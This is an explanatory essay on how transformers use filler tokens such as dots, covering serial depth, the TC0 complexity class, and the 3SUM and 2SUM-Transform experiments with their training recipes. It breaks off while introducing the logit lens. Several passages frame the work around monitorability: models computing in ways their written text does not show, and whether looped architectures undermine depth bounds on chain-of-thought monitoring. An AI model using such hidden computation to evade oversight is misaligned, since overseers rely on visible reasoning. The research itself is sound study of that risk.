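# How transformers learn to compute with filler tokens, and what training it takes

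## Filler tokens, and the difference between being able to compute something and being able to learn it

Language models produce text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Filler tokens, such as repeated dots or the numbers in a count from 1 to 100, stand between a question and its answer and carry no information about the problem. On hard problems, models usually do better if they first write out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought. The steps may help by breaking the problem into easier parts, by giving the model more computation before it answers, or both. Dots supply the extra computation without the steps, so *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) used them to separate the two effects. The motivation was partly practical, because developers judge and correct models largely by the text they produce, and a model that does better with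 dots is doing computation that the text doesn't show.

### Hidden states, layers and attention

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and adds information about the token's position in the text. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes one new vector for every position, called the hidden state of that position at that layer. A model with 40 layers therefore produces 50 × 40 = 2,000 hidden states for a text of 50 tokens.

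Inside a layer, a mechanism called attention gathers information across positions. For each position it forms a weighted sum over the hidden states that the previous layer left there and at earlier positions, with larger weights where the contents match what the position is looking up. A small feedforward network then transforms the result at each position separately. In a simplified version of the definition that Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, use, the hidden state h at position i after layer k is

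h(i, k) = f( h(i, k−1) + Σ a(i, j) · V · h(j, k−1) ), summed over all positions j up to and including i,

where the a(i, j) are the attention weights, V is a matrix of learned numbers and f is the feedforward network. Everything on the right-hand side comes from layer k−1. A computer can therefore work out layer k at all positions of a given text at once, and nothing at layer k can use a result from layer k or above. The number of layers is the same for an easy question and a hard one. At the top of the stack, the last position's hidden state yields a probability for every possible next token. The model picks one, appends it to the text and runs again.

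### One question in three formats

The question "What is 17 × 3 + 24 × 2?" is an example short enough to trace, though a current model needs no help to answer it.

- Immediate answer: the question, then "99".
- Chain of thought: the question, then "17 × 3 = 51, 24 × 2 = 48, 51 + 48 = 99", then "99".
- Filler tokens: the question, then ". . . . . .", then "99".

If the model must answer immediately, it can compute only at the positions of the question's tokens. It may start on 17 × 3 at the "3", where both factors are visible, but it can't compute the second product until the "2" near the end. It must finish both products and their sum by the top layer of the last position.

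Each dot adds another column of hidden states, one per layer, and each of these states can draw on the entire question. One dot's column might compute 17 × 3 while the next computes 24 × 2. A few layers further up, the position that produces the answer gets both results through attention and adds them. At each dot, the model usually only has to predict another dot, which is easy, so most of the hidden state is available for other work. Pfau and colleagues point out that the usefulness of filler depends on this spare capacity and not on the dot itself. Because all dots are the same token, the network can only use their positions to give them different jobs. The dots must also come after the question, because a position cannot attend to later text. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), a study of filler in open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), reports no gain on its tasks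 from filler placed before the question.

Written steps add columns, as dots do, but they also carry results from later layers back to the first, which dots cannot do. When the model writes "51", a result that existed only near the top of the stack becomes an input token. Every later position can then use it from the first layer on, and the addition 51 + 48 can start with the full stack of layers ahead of it. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) stresses that in an ordinary transformer, information can get from later layers back to earlier ones only this way. If the model has L layers and writes T tokens before it answers, the longest possible sequence of dependent layer computations grows from L to about T × L, whereas with T dots it remains L.

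### Width against depth

London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, say that a chain of thought makes the computation deeper, while filler, which they call pause tokens, makes it wider. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure depth as the longest chain of elementary operations, such as one addition or one multiplication, that a model can run between one readable token and the next. For the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, their upper bound is 11,322 + 20 · log₂ T operations on a text of T tokens. Doubling the length of the text with dots therefore adds only 20 operations to a bound of more than 11,000, and those 20 come only from attention having more terms to add up.

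Width can partly substitute for depth. Suppose a second step depends on the result of a first, which has ten possible results. The model can use ten dots to compute the second step for all ten cases while it computes the first step at another position, then select the right case at the answer position. This saves some layers but wastes nine of the ten computations. The number of cases multiplies with each further dependent step, so the method soon needs too many dots to be practical. Still, a gain from dots on a problem with several steps does not by itself contradict the ceiling on depth.

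The ceiling on serial depth has been fairly stable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar count and finds that depth in open-weight models has grown slowly over recent years, with none of the models that reason in writing above 17,000. But this ceiling is for ordinary transformers. A looped transformer sends its hidden states through the same block of layers several times, and a latent-reasoning model feeds hidden states back in as input without turning them into tokens. According to some reporting, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may be looped, though the company's chief scientist puts the depth of its computation within a factor of two of GPT-4's. *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* (MBaert, 2026) points out that in some looped designs, the early passes at one token can use what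 the late passes at previous tokens stored. Filler dots in such a model could therefore add depth as well as width. The small models that Pfau and colleagues trained were ordinary four-layer transformers, so the ceiling applies to them.

Complexity theory states this limit precisely using TC0, the class of problems that a circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers of logic gates, where the number of gates grows only polynomially with the input length n (like n² or n³, not 2ⁿ) and a gate may test whether more than a set number of its inputs are on. Transformers that answer immediately can solve only problems in this class. Pfau and colleagues explain that adding polynomially many dots does not let them solve problems outside it, because the padded input's length is still polynomial in n, so the number of gates is too, and the number of layers has not changed. Under standard conjectures,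 TC0 excludes problems such as deciding whether a path connects two points in a network or evaluating a nested logical formula, so dots cannot replace long sequential reasoning. This rules out a single transformer that solves such a problem for inputs of every length, but it does not settle whether a given model with 60 or 100 layers can answer a particular question of ordinary size.

A long enough chain of thought overcomes the limit. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that written steps add little power if their number grows logarithmically with the input length, but add substantial power on sequential problems if it grows linearly. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that T written steps are enough to solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can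 solve.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) that slightly idealized transformers with polynomially many filler tokens can solve every problem in TC0. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026), Svete, Merrill and colleagues showed that this power depends mainly on the number of layers and the precision of the arithmetic, and hardly on the type of attention or the size of the hidden state. It is less certain whether transformers need filler to solve all these problems. London and Kanade proved that filler adds power to models that store each number with a fixed number of bits. For models whose precision grows slowly with the input, they could not rule out that a transformer without filler does equally well, because doing so would require lower bounds on circuits that are a long-standing open problem.

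### Expressible and learnable

London and Kanade prove their result by construction. They take a circuit and reserve one filler position for each gate and each wire. Each dot's positional information identifies the gate or wire it stands for. One transformer layer copies values along the wires and the next combines them at the gates, so two transformer layers carry out one layer of the circuit. London and Kanade choose the weights themselves, without any training (the weights are the adjustable numbers in a network, such as the entries of V above).

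A task is expressible if some setting of the weights solves it. It is learnable if training actually finds such a setting.

Training starts from random weights and a collection of example texts. At each position, the target is the token that actually comes next. The loss measures how badly the model predicted the target. It equals −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the target, so it is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 2.3 when p is 0.1. An algorithm called gradient descent calculates which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, moves all the weights slightly, and repeats this many thousands of times. Supervision is the general term for the targets used in training.

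So training only ever takes small downhill steps from wherever it happens to be, and a good setting may exist that no such path reaches. *Provable Failure of Language Models in Learning Majority Boolean Logic* (2025) draws attention to this gap: theorems on what transformers can express let the weights take any values, while gradient descent restricts how they evolve. A failed training run is accordingly ambiguous. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) distinguishes a model that is too small for its task from one that is large enough but faces a loss landscape too rugged for gradient descent to cross. (The landscape is the loss pictured as height over all possible settings of the weights.)

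The best-studied case is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an even number of ones. Parity is in TC0 and transformers can express it, but experimenters have repeatedly found it very hard to train them to compute it. Hahn and Rofin attribute this difficulty to parity's sensitivity, since flipping any single bit flips the answer. They prove that the wedight settings that produce such sensitive functions are isolated points, where a tiny change gives a very different function on long inputs. Another example is tasks that chain several functions together, which *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) describes as surprisingly easy to express but hard to learn in repeated experiments. The paper also notes that most hardness proofs show only that some worst-case member of a family of functions is hard, so they are little help in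 judging whether a particular function is hard.

Learnability, unlike expressibility, also depends on the training data. The same network can fail on one set of examples and succeed on another that poses the same problems with different targets. If the training text contains the written steps of the sum above, "51" and "48" are both targets, and a mistake in either product produces its own correction. Training with a target for every intermediate value is called dense supervision. If the text contains dots instead, the target at nearly every dot is another dot, which the model learns to predict almost at once and which has nothing to do with arithmetic. Only the "99" at the end bears on the problem. Its correction reaches the hidden states at the dots through attention, but it reflects the error in the final answer and does not identify which product was wrong, or even that there were products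 to compute. Pfau and colleagues regard this as one of two obstacles to learning. The other is that the reasoning people write down is mostly sequential, with later steps that depend on earlier ones, and dots processed in parallel cannot reproduce it. London and Kanade likewise found that filler helped only when training provided explicit targets for steps that can run in parallel, and they leave open whether gradient descent can ever learn everything that the dots make expressible.

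Sachan (2023) found in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 gained nothing from filler. A year later, Pfau and colleagues taught small transformers to use dots as filler on an artificial problem about triples that sum to zero, but this worked only with one kind of training data. Greenblatt (2025) then reported in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats to improve (no-CoT) math performance* that many released models gain from filler without training aimed at it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, for example, went from 45% to 51% on a set of competition problems. These results raise the question of what learning to use filler tokens requires.

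## What a row of dots can compute: the 3SUM and 2SUM-Transform tasks

Pfau and colleagues wanted to test whether dots can help a transformer compute. They needed problems that a small transformer fails to solve in a single pass but that split into many pieces, each of which can be computed independently. They built two, 3SUM and 2SUM-Transform, whose solutions are simple enough to follow dot by dot.

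### 3SUM

The input to 3SUM is a list of n tuples, each with the same number of digits. The question is whether three different tuples in the list sum to zero in every digit, modulo 10. Modulo 10 means that only the last digit of each sum counts and nothing carries over, so 7 + 3 gives 0, and 73 + 27 gives 90. If x_i is the i-th tuple and ∃ means "there exists", the answer is True when

∃i ∃j ∃k: x_i + x_j + x_k = 0 (mod 10, in every digit), with i, j and k all different.

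The 3SUM task takes its name from a classical problem about ordinary numbers that the textbook algorithm solves in about n² steps. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) reduced this to about n^1.9992, but the result concerns running time on ordinary computers, not what a transformer can do in a fixed number of layers.

Pfau and colleagues illustrate the task with the tuples 01, 10, 73 and 27, labelled A to D. One way to solve it is to add every pair and check whether the list contains the tuple that brings the sum to 00.

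| Pair | Sum | Tuple that would complete it | In the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A + B | 11 | 99 | no |
| A + C | 74 | 36 | no |
| A + D | 28 | 82 | no |
| B + C | 83 | 27 | yes, D |
| B + D | 37 | 73 | yes, C |
| C + D | 90 | 10 | yes, B |

The sum of B and C is 83, and 83 + 27 = 00, so the answer is True. The last three rows all succeed because they add the same triple, B, C and D, each with a different member last. The method suits dots because no row depends on any other.

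### One dot for each pair

Suppose six dots follow the four tuples, one for each row of the table. The position of each dot determines which pair it handles.

In the first layer, each dot puts half its attention on each of its two tuples. Each tuple enters the model as a single vector with ten entries per digit, where a 1 marks the digit's value. For the first digit of B and C, the average of the two vectors has 0.5 in the entry for 1 and 0.5 in the entry for 7. The average doesn't show which digit came from which tuple, but the order doesn't affect the sum, and the feedforward network can turn 1 and 7 into 8. The hidden state at this dot now holds 83.

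In the next layer, each dot attends to all the tuples again, this time to find one that completes its sum. Attention is good at this kind of matching. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023), in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, show how to do it by placing numbers around a circle. If s is the sum at the dot and x is a tuple, the attention score is

c · Σ cos(2π(s + x)/10), summed over the digits,

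where c is a large constant. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when that digit of s + x is 0 modulo 10. Leaving out the factor c, the dot with 83 gives A a score of −0.5, B 0.5, C −1.8 and D 2. The maximum for two digits is 2, and because c is large, even a near miss gets almost no weight. Sanford and colleagues also add a blank token whose score is always the maximum. If no tuple matches, nearly all the weight goes to the blank, and otherwise the matching tuples take at least half, so the feedforward network can easily tell the two cases apart.

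The match must not be one of the dot's own two tuples. For example, 01 and 08 sum to 09, and adding 01 would complete the triple, but 01 is already in the pair. The model can use positional information to exclude such cases.

In a third layer, the position that produces the answer attends to all six dots and outputs True if there is a match at any of them. The computation takes three layers however long the list is, so it fits in the four-layer models that Pfau and colleagues trained. The architecture can carry out this algorithm, but a trained model may not use exactly this one.

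The number of pairs among n tuples is n(n − 1)/2.

| Tuples in the list | Pairs, with one dot each | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 8 | 28 | 56 |
| 14 | 91 | 364 |

More digits per tuple make the task harder but don't add pairs, so they don't require more dots. Pfau and colleagues used 184 dots in runs with 14 tuples, about two per pair, because the dots replaced written steps that took two tokens per pair.

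One dot per pair is enough, but not the minimum. The method finds every triple three times, so it could skip the pairs that include the last tuple and use 78 dots for 14 tuples. A wide enough hidden state could also hold several sums at once. Svete and colleagues note that existing constructions don't establish how few filler tokens a given problem needs.

### Why a single pass should fail on long lists

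Without dots, the model has to store the pair sums at the positions of the tuples themselves. In a list of 14 tuples, the 13th position could hold that tuple's sums with the 12 before it, and the model could then check at the 14th whether the last tuple completes any of them. But one hidden state would have to hold 12 separate sums, and attention would have to check each of them for a match. The longer the list, the more sums the model has to store at each position. A short list may still fit, and the small models did learn to solve lists of six tuples without dots.

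Each attention weight links two positions, so one layer over n positions has about n² attention weights, while the number of triples grows like n³. Pfau and colleagues argue that 3SUM should therefore exceed what the model can express when the list is long enough. They call this argument heuristic, and only part of it has a proof.

The proven limit applies to a single attention layer. Sanford and colleagues study a close relative of 3SUM in which the inputs are single numbers, the modulus M is larger than the number of inputs N, and the model must report for each input whether it belongs to a triple that sums to zero. They prove that one layer can do this only if m · p · H is at least about N / log log N, where m is the size of the vectors that attention works with, p is the number of bits per number, and H is the number of attention heads (copies of the attention mechanism that run side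 by side). The layer therefore has to grow almost in proportion to the input. For pairs instead of triples, a single head with m = 3 is enough at any input length.

In the proof, two people, Alice and Bob, each hold a subset of the same n items and want to know whether they have any item in common. By a known theorem, they must exchange at least n bits in the worst case. They build an input for the transformer whose first number is 0. For each item i that she holds, Alice adds the number i, and for each item i that he holds, Bob adds M − i. They fill the remaining places with a number that doesn't affect the answer. Since 0 + i + (M − i) is zero modulo M, the first number belongs to a triple exactly when Alice and Bob share an item. Attention only computes sums over the inputs, so each of them can add up their own half and send the other the result, which takes roughly m · p · H · log log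 N bits. A small layer that solved the task would therefore let them find out whether they share an item with fewer bits than the theorem allows.

*Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (2025) also proves that one layer cannot solve the task if the layer's size grows more slowly than every fixed power of the input length.

For models with many layers, as real ones have, the limit is only a conjecture. This proof cannot simply be extended to them because, as Sanford and colleagues point out, the inputs that Alice and Bob build are easy for two layers. They conjecture that a transformer of any depth must still grow as some power of the input length. They reason that an attention head can bring information about only around m · p inputs into any one position. If the members of a triple are at random places in a long list, it is then unlikely that any position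 ever receives information about two of them, which it would need to match against the third. But this assumes that the choice of inputs to combine is independent of where the triple is. A network might use early layers to narrow down the candidates, and no proof rules this out.

Even if the conjecture is true, it implies little about lists as short as those in the experiments. Pfau and colleagues calculate that, by the estimates of Sanford and colleagues, a transformer with just 10 million parameters could handle up to 10,000 tuples. Their own 34-million-parameter model was already close to chance at 12 tuples without dots. They conclude that the estimate is unrealistically generous and suggest that an analysis of what training can find would be more realistic. It therefore remains unclear whether a four-layer network without dots cannot express the solution for 12 tuples or only fails to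 learn it. The modulus is also fixed, so there are only 1,000 possible three-digit tuples. A sufficiently wide network could record which of them occur and check that record against a stored table of triples, however long the list is.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that linking only pairs is the obstacle. *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations* (2025) compares standard attention on a version of this task with two architectures that combine three positions at a time. Standard attention consistently did worse than both architectures as training data and the number of layers increased. But these networks were also trained, so the gap could be due to how well they learned as much as to what they can express.

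### Nested quantifiers and the n^k rule

The definition of 3SUM has three nested "there exists" phrases, called quantifiers, so its quantifier depth is 3. Pfau and colleagues conjecture that deep nesting makes a problem too hard for a transformer that answers immediately, and that filler becomes useful when the depth exceeds 2. They also say that a problem of depth k needs only about n^k dots, one for each way of choosing values for the k variables.

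For 3SUM this would mean n³ dots, or 2,744 for a list of 14, compared with 91 for the method above. The rule uses more dots than 3SUM needs because it assigns one to every choice of i, j and k, whereas the pair method uses attention to find the third tuple. The rule gives enough dots for any problem of a given form, but a particular problem may need fewer.

The rule may be hard for a transformer to follow because it has to work out each dot's assignment from the dot's position. With four tuples numbered 0 to 3 and k = 3, there are 64 dots, and the assignments come from repeated division by 4. For dot 27, dividing 27 by 4 gives 6 with remainder 3, dividing 6 by 4 gives 1 with remainder 2, and dividing 1 by 4 gives 0 with remainder 1. Dot 27 therefore handles tuples 3, 2 and 1, which are D, C and B. Pfau and colleagues caution that it isn't clear that a transformer can compute these remainders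 for all positions with standard positional encodings (the usual ways of representing each token's position). In their experiments, they made this easier by adding extra positional information to the data.

A year later, Merrill and Sabharwal proved a version of the rule for idealized transformers. In their version, the number of filler tokens depends on the number of distinct variables in the formula, not the quantifier depth, and a formula can often reuse a variable name once the earlier use is finished. With k variables, n^k filler tokens suffice, and the number of layers depends only on how deeply the formula is nested. Each filler token represents one assignment of values to the variables and stores whether each part of the formula is true under that assignment. The layers evaluate the formula from the innermost part outwards. To evaluate "there exists x", a token attends equally to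 the n tokens that share its values for all the other variables, which gives the fraction of them where the inner part is true. If it is true for at least one, the fraction is at least 1/n, so the network can test whether the fraction exceeds 1/(2n).

Their construction needs no positional encodings, because a transformer that attends only to earlier tokens can compute positions from that restriction alone. This removes the caveat for the idealized model, which attends only to the highest-scoring positions and splits attention evenly among ties. Ordinary attention can approximate this for inputs of a fixed length, but the approximation breaks down as inputs get longer.

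Merrill and Sabharwal prove that filler is enough, but not that a transformer needs it. Svete and colleagues conjecture that a transformer whose size grows only slowly with the input cannot solve every problem in the class TC0 without filler. Their reason is again that attention limits parallel work to about n², while a problem in the class may require n³ or more. Even if the conjecture were proved, 3SUM might not be one of the problems that need filler.

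### 2SUM-Transform

The second task shows that filler can help even when the model only has to consider pairs. In plain 2SUM, the model counts the pairs of tuples that sum to zero modulo 10, which a standard transformer can do in a single pass. Pfau and colleagues made the task harder by using ten random shifts, each of which adds its own fixed offset to every digit in the list. Each example uses one of the ten, and the model sees the shifted tuples followed by a token that identifies the shift. The offsets never appear in the input, so the model has to learn them during training.

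Suppose the true tuples are 12, 98 and 45. One pair sums to zero (12 + 98 = 00), so the answer is 1. If shift 3 adds 30, 05 and 61, the model reads

42 93 06 P3.

Suppose shift 7 adds 20, 31 and 11. If the same digits were followed by P7, the true tuples would be 22, 62 and 95. No two of these sum to zero, so the answer would be 0.

Because P3 comes last, the model cannot use the shift at the positions of 42, 93 and 06. Normally it could start comparing tuples as it reads them, but here it cannot decode them until it reaches P3. If it answered immediately after that, it would have to do all the decoding and comparing that depends on the shift at P3.

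The filler in this task is a copy of the shifted input with a dot after each tuple:

42 93 06 P3 42 . 93 . 06 .

The copy adds no information to the question, but its positions come after P3. At the second 42, the model can subtract 30 to get 12, and at later positions it can recover 98 and 45. The next layer can compare the recovered tuples with one another, and the model counts the matches at the answer position. In the chain-of-thought version, the true tuples replace the dots, so the sequence after P3 reads 42 12 93 98 06 45. Both versions need only twice as many extra tokens as there are tuples, far fewer than 3SUM needs for long lists.

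A model without filler can get around the problem by preparing for all ten shifts while it reads and selecting the right result at the end. Pfau and colleagues estimate that this takes 10 · n² comparisons instead of n². The task is therefore possible without filler, but it requires much more computation from the same hidden states. Models trained to answer immediately did clearly worse.

An idealized transformer with L layers could decode the tuples at their own positions if every position could attend to the whole input, including later tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer that attends only to earlier tokens can exactly reproduce the output of any such model if it is given L · n filler tokens, arranged as L blocks of n. Each block computes one layer by attending to the block before it, which already represents the entire input.

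Pfau and colleagues see 2SUM-Transform as an example of a common format, a long document followed by a question about it. Before the question appears, a model can only predict which facts in the document will matter.

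## The training that works: written-out steps mixed with dots

The algorithms for 3SUM and 2SUM-Transform show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Pfau and colleagues found such weights by training on a set in which half of the examples spelled out every pair sum and the other half had dots in the same places. Training failed with examples that had only dots and with examples that used a more natural style of written reasoning.

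### The recipe

The network is a scaled-down Llama, a transformer design from Meta, with 4 layers, hidden states of 384 numbers, 6 attention heads and 34 million parameters. It starts from random weights, so everything it can do comes from its training examples. Pfau and colleagues train it on 10 million examples for five epochs, or full passes through the data, and test it on another 2,000.

For the tuples 01, 10, 73 and 27, labelled A to D, the two kinds of training sequence look like this:

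| | Question | Between question and answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written-out sequence | A01 B10 C73 D27 : | AB 11 AC 74 AD 28 BC D BD C CD B | ANS True |
| Dot sequence | A01 B10 C73 D27 : | . . . . . . . . . . . . | ANS True |
| Loss | none on the tuples | on every token | on every token |

The written-out sequence lists the sum of each pair in a fixed order. If a third tuple completes the triple, its letter replaces the sum, so B and C get "D" instead of 83. The written steps therefore show the result of searching for a match as well as the addition. In the example that Pfau and colleagues print, three pairs have a match, but only the last one gets a letter. The chain of thought is parallelizable because each entry depends only on the question.

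To save computing time, Pfau and colleagues shorten the actual sequences by keeping one random letter of each pair and one random digit of each sum, so the steps above might become "A 1 C 4 D 2 B D D C C B". The network can't predict which digit will be kept. To get the lowest loss, it has to divide its probability evenly among the digits of the sum, so it must still compute all of them.

Fourteen tuples form 91 pairs, so the 5 million written-out examples contain about 455 million pair results as targets. Each example in the dot half has only one informative target, the final True or False.

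Each tuple enters the network as a single vector instead of separate digit tokens, which makes the input easier to process than a language model's input normally is. Pfau and colleagues chose this format to save computation. They estimate that using one token per digit would have required longer lists and two to four times as much computation to show the same benefit from dots. This is probably because separate digits would give the immediate-answer network more positions to compute at.

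### How the written half can teach the dots

Pfau and colleagues conclude that learning to use filler takes dense supervision, but they also call dense supervision of filler impossible. These claims are compatible because the first is about the training set as a whole and the second is about the dot sequences. All the dense targets are on sequences without dots, so the skill has to carry over to the sequences with dots. Both kinds of sequence run through the same weights, so when gradient descent adjusts the weights to predict "74" in a sequence without dots, it also changes what the network computes at the dots.

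This can't happen automatically, because the network has to do different things in the two formats. In the dot sequences, it has to work out which pair belongs at a dot from the dot's position alone. In the full written-out form, the letters "AC" in front of the sum would identify the pair. The shortened form keeps only one of the two letters, so the network still has to get the other from the position. Pfau and colleagues describe the shortening as superficial, but it may have made the written-out half of the data better training for the dot sequences. They didn't test this.

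Dots also require the network to finish each sum and its match at least one layer earlier than written steps do. A written step only has to be correct at the top of the fourth layer, where the network predicts the next token. With dots, the answer position must collect the results through attention, and its fourth layer can use only what the third layer left at the dots. The network also has to find the match in the hidden states, whereas at the end of a written-out sequence it can check whether a letter appears where a sum should be. Only the final answers of the dot sequences train the network to finish earlier and to find the match in the hidden states. This suggests that the written half teaches the pair computations and the dot half teaches the network to use them without writing them out.

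When Pfau and colleagues left out the written half, or replaced it with steps that depend on one another, the dots brought little or no benefit, so the content of the written half matters. But every successful mixture they report is half and half, and they didn't vary the number of sums that have targets, so it's unclear how dense the supervision has to be. They infer, without testing it directly, that the network runs the written algorithm at the dots. The written half might instead only move the weights to a region where training on the final answers is enough for the network to learn some other method.

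In 2SUM-Transform, the written steps supervise only part of the computation. They give the true tuples that the shift has disguised, but they don't show which pairs sum to zero, so the network has to learn the comparing and counting from the final answer alone. Plain 2SUM needs no filler, so this part may be easy to learn without help. Perhaps only the steps the network can't learn without help need targets, but two artificial tasks are weak evidence for this.

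### Accuracy with and without dots

Networks learned 3SUM on lists of six three-digit tuples both with and without dots, but the gap in accuracy between the two grew with the length of the list. The table gives the accuracies for lists of 12, along with those for 2SUM-Transform.

| Task | Written-out steps | Dots | Immediate answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM, 12 tuples of 3 digits | 100% | 100% | 66% |
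| 2SUM-Transform | 95.1% | 93.6% | 78.7% |

The same trained network produced the results with written steps and with dots. A separate network produced the immediate answers, so the gap between its results and the others may reflect the training method as well as the way of answering.

Pfau and colleagues describe 66% accuracy as near-random. Random guessing would get 50%, but they don't report how many of the 3SUM lists have the answer True, so some of the 66% may come from favouring the more common answer.

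The immediate-answer network can solve 3SUM with six tuples, so the paper argues that its failure with 12 can't be due to a flaw in how the data present the task. The network might still be able to express a solution for longer lists but be unable to learn it.

#### How strong the baseline is

The immediate-answer networks trained for 25 epochs instead of 5, so they received five times as many weight updates, but on much shorter sequences. With 12 tuples, a sequence has about 150 positions with dots and about 15 without, so the immediate-answer network processed only about half as many positions in total. For most list lengths, the loss seems to have leveled off within 25 epochs. The exception is lists of eight, where Pfau and colleagues say their figure probably understates what longer training would achieve.

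Pfau and colleagues also used different settings for the two methods. With the settings of the dot runs, the immediate-answer runs were unstable and their loss sometimes jumped. So for those runs they raised the weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, from 0.01 to 0.1, and lowered the limit on the size of each gradient from 1 to 0.5. They used standard defaults and didn't search for the best settings for either method. A better-tuned baseline might score higher, but it would have to gain 34 points to close the gap at 12 tuples.

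The reported accuracy for each run is the best across all epochs. This slightly favours the immediate-answer networks, which have more chances at a lucky score because they train for 25 epochs rather than five. With 2,000 test examples, the sampling error of a 66% score is about one percentage point, so the choice of epoch can't explain the gap on 3SUM.

A more serious concern is that the networks with dots also saw written-out steps in training, while the baseline for the 12-tuple comparison saw none. Those steps might have improved the baseline's immediate answers too. Pfau and colleagues did try baselines trained half on written steps and half on immediate answers. On 2SUM-Transform these did worse than networks trained only on immediate answers, but on 3SUM with eight tuples they did better, so written steps can help even when the network has no dots to use. Pfau and colleagues say they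 varied the training data to get the strongest baseline in each experiment.

#### More digits instead of longer lists

Longer lists need many more dots, so a model with many more layers might need an impractical number of dots before they helped. Pfau and colleagues therefore also made the task harder by adding digits to each tuple, which takes no extra dots. With eight tuples, dots began to help once each tuple had six digits, while with ten tuples, three digits were enough.

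Pfau and colleagues describe the baseline for the eight-tuple experiment in two incompatible ways. In one description, the network trains on a mixture of chains of thought and immediate answers and is tested without dots. In the other, it trains on a mixture of dot sequences and instance-adaptive chains of thought and is tested on dot sequences. If the second description is correct, the "no-filler" network did have dots, and the experiment compares two ways of teaching a network to use them. The ten-tuple experiment is safer evidence because its baseline trained on instance-adaptive chains of thought and immediate answers. Pfau and colleagues also report that eight-tuple networks trained only on immediate answers did worse than the ambiguous baseline.

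Pfau and colleagues expected adding whole numbers to be too simple for large models to gain from filler, because even their small network needed six-digit tuples before it benefited on lists of eight. They thought natural-language tasks might be more suitable. *Reading Between the Dots* has since reported gains in large open-weight models on a task called 2-fact addition.

#### 2SUM-Transform

On 2SUM-Transform, dots recover about 90% of the benefit of written steps (14.9 of 16.4 percentage points). The comparison with the immediate answer is less clear-cut than on 3SUM, because answering immediately already got 78.7% right. Networks reach 75% within the first epoch. Because the immediate-answer network improved little after that, Pfau and colleagues conclude that it learned little beyond the statistics of the answers. But a network that ignored its input could score at most 63%, by always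 giving the most common answer, so the immediate-answer network must have learned something about the tuples as well.

All three 2SUM-Transform accuracies are the best of five runs from different random starting weights. The runs varied considerably, so these accuracies show what the training can achieve but not how often it does. The 1.5-point difference between written steps and dots is also weak evidence of a real difference, because sampling error alone could produce it if each format accounted for half of the 2,000 test examples.

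#### One small network and two parallel tasks

All of these results come from one four-layer design, and Pfau and colleagues picked both tasks because each splits into independent pieces. *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* argues that people have overestimated what the experiments imply, because a chain of thought also makes longer sequential reasoning possible. It treats the work as evidence that language models can't carry out long reasoning in secret. The experiments don't test this, since neither 3SUM nor 2SUM-Transform requires a long series of dependent steps.

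### Retraining the last layer with fewer dots

A network could reach high accuracy on dot sequences without using the dots. It might have learned a better method from the written half and be applying it at the positions of the tuples. To check this, Pfau and colleagues took a network trained on lists of 14 three-digit tuples with 184 dots. They froze the weights of the earlier layers and retrained only the final attention layer to give the answer from fewer dots, separately for each number of dots.

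Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98% at about 110 dots, 60% of the full number. Since the frozen layers were the same every time, the extra dots must have supplied information the last layer could use.

A retrained layer can learn to solve part of the problem itself, so more dots might raise accuracy simply by giving it more material to work with. To check this, Pfau and colleagues ran the same test on an easier task, lists of ten single digits, which another network had solved perfectly without any dots. The retrained layer reached 100% accuracy with only 2% of the original dots, the smallest share they tried. Extra dots therefore don't always raise accuracy in this kind of test, but they do on the version of the task that the network can't solve without them.

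The control doesn't entirely separate what the frozen layers compute from what the retrained last layer computes. The single-digit task is so easy that the last layer may not need the dots, whereas on the harder task it could still do some of the matching. Pfau and colleagues don't report a closer comparison, which would retrain the last layer of a network trained on the same hard lists and dots that never learned to use the dots.

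The 98% also leaves it unclear where the network does its computation. Pfau and colleagues explain that it should need only about half of the dots, since there are about two per pair. But suppose the network follows the layout of the written steps and the 110 remaining dots are the first ones in the row. They would then cover the first 55 pairs, which are all the pairs that include one of the first five tuples. The network would miss any triple drawn entirely from the other nine tuples, which is 84 of the 364 possible triples. If half of the lists contained exactly one matching triple, at a random place, accuracy would be about 88% rather than 98%.

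A score of 98% suggests that the network doesn't reproduce each written step at its own dot. It might pack the sums more tightly, or the tuple positions and the retrained layer might make up for the missing pairs. The freezing test therefore supports the claim that the dots carry useful computation, but it doesn't show whether that computation is the algorithm from the written half.

### Decoding the steps behind the dots

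Bharadwaj (2024), in *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for the written steps inside a network of the same design, trained on a mixture of dots and written-out 3SUM solutions. Bharadwaj used the logit lens, which treats the hidden state after an early layer as if it were the final one. It multiplies the hidden state h by the network's output matrix W to get a score for every possible token. The highest-scoring token is the one the network would predict if it stopped at that layer.

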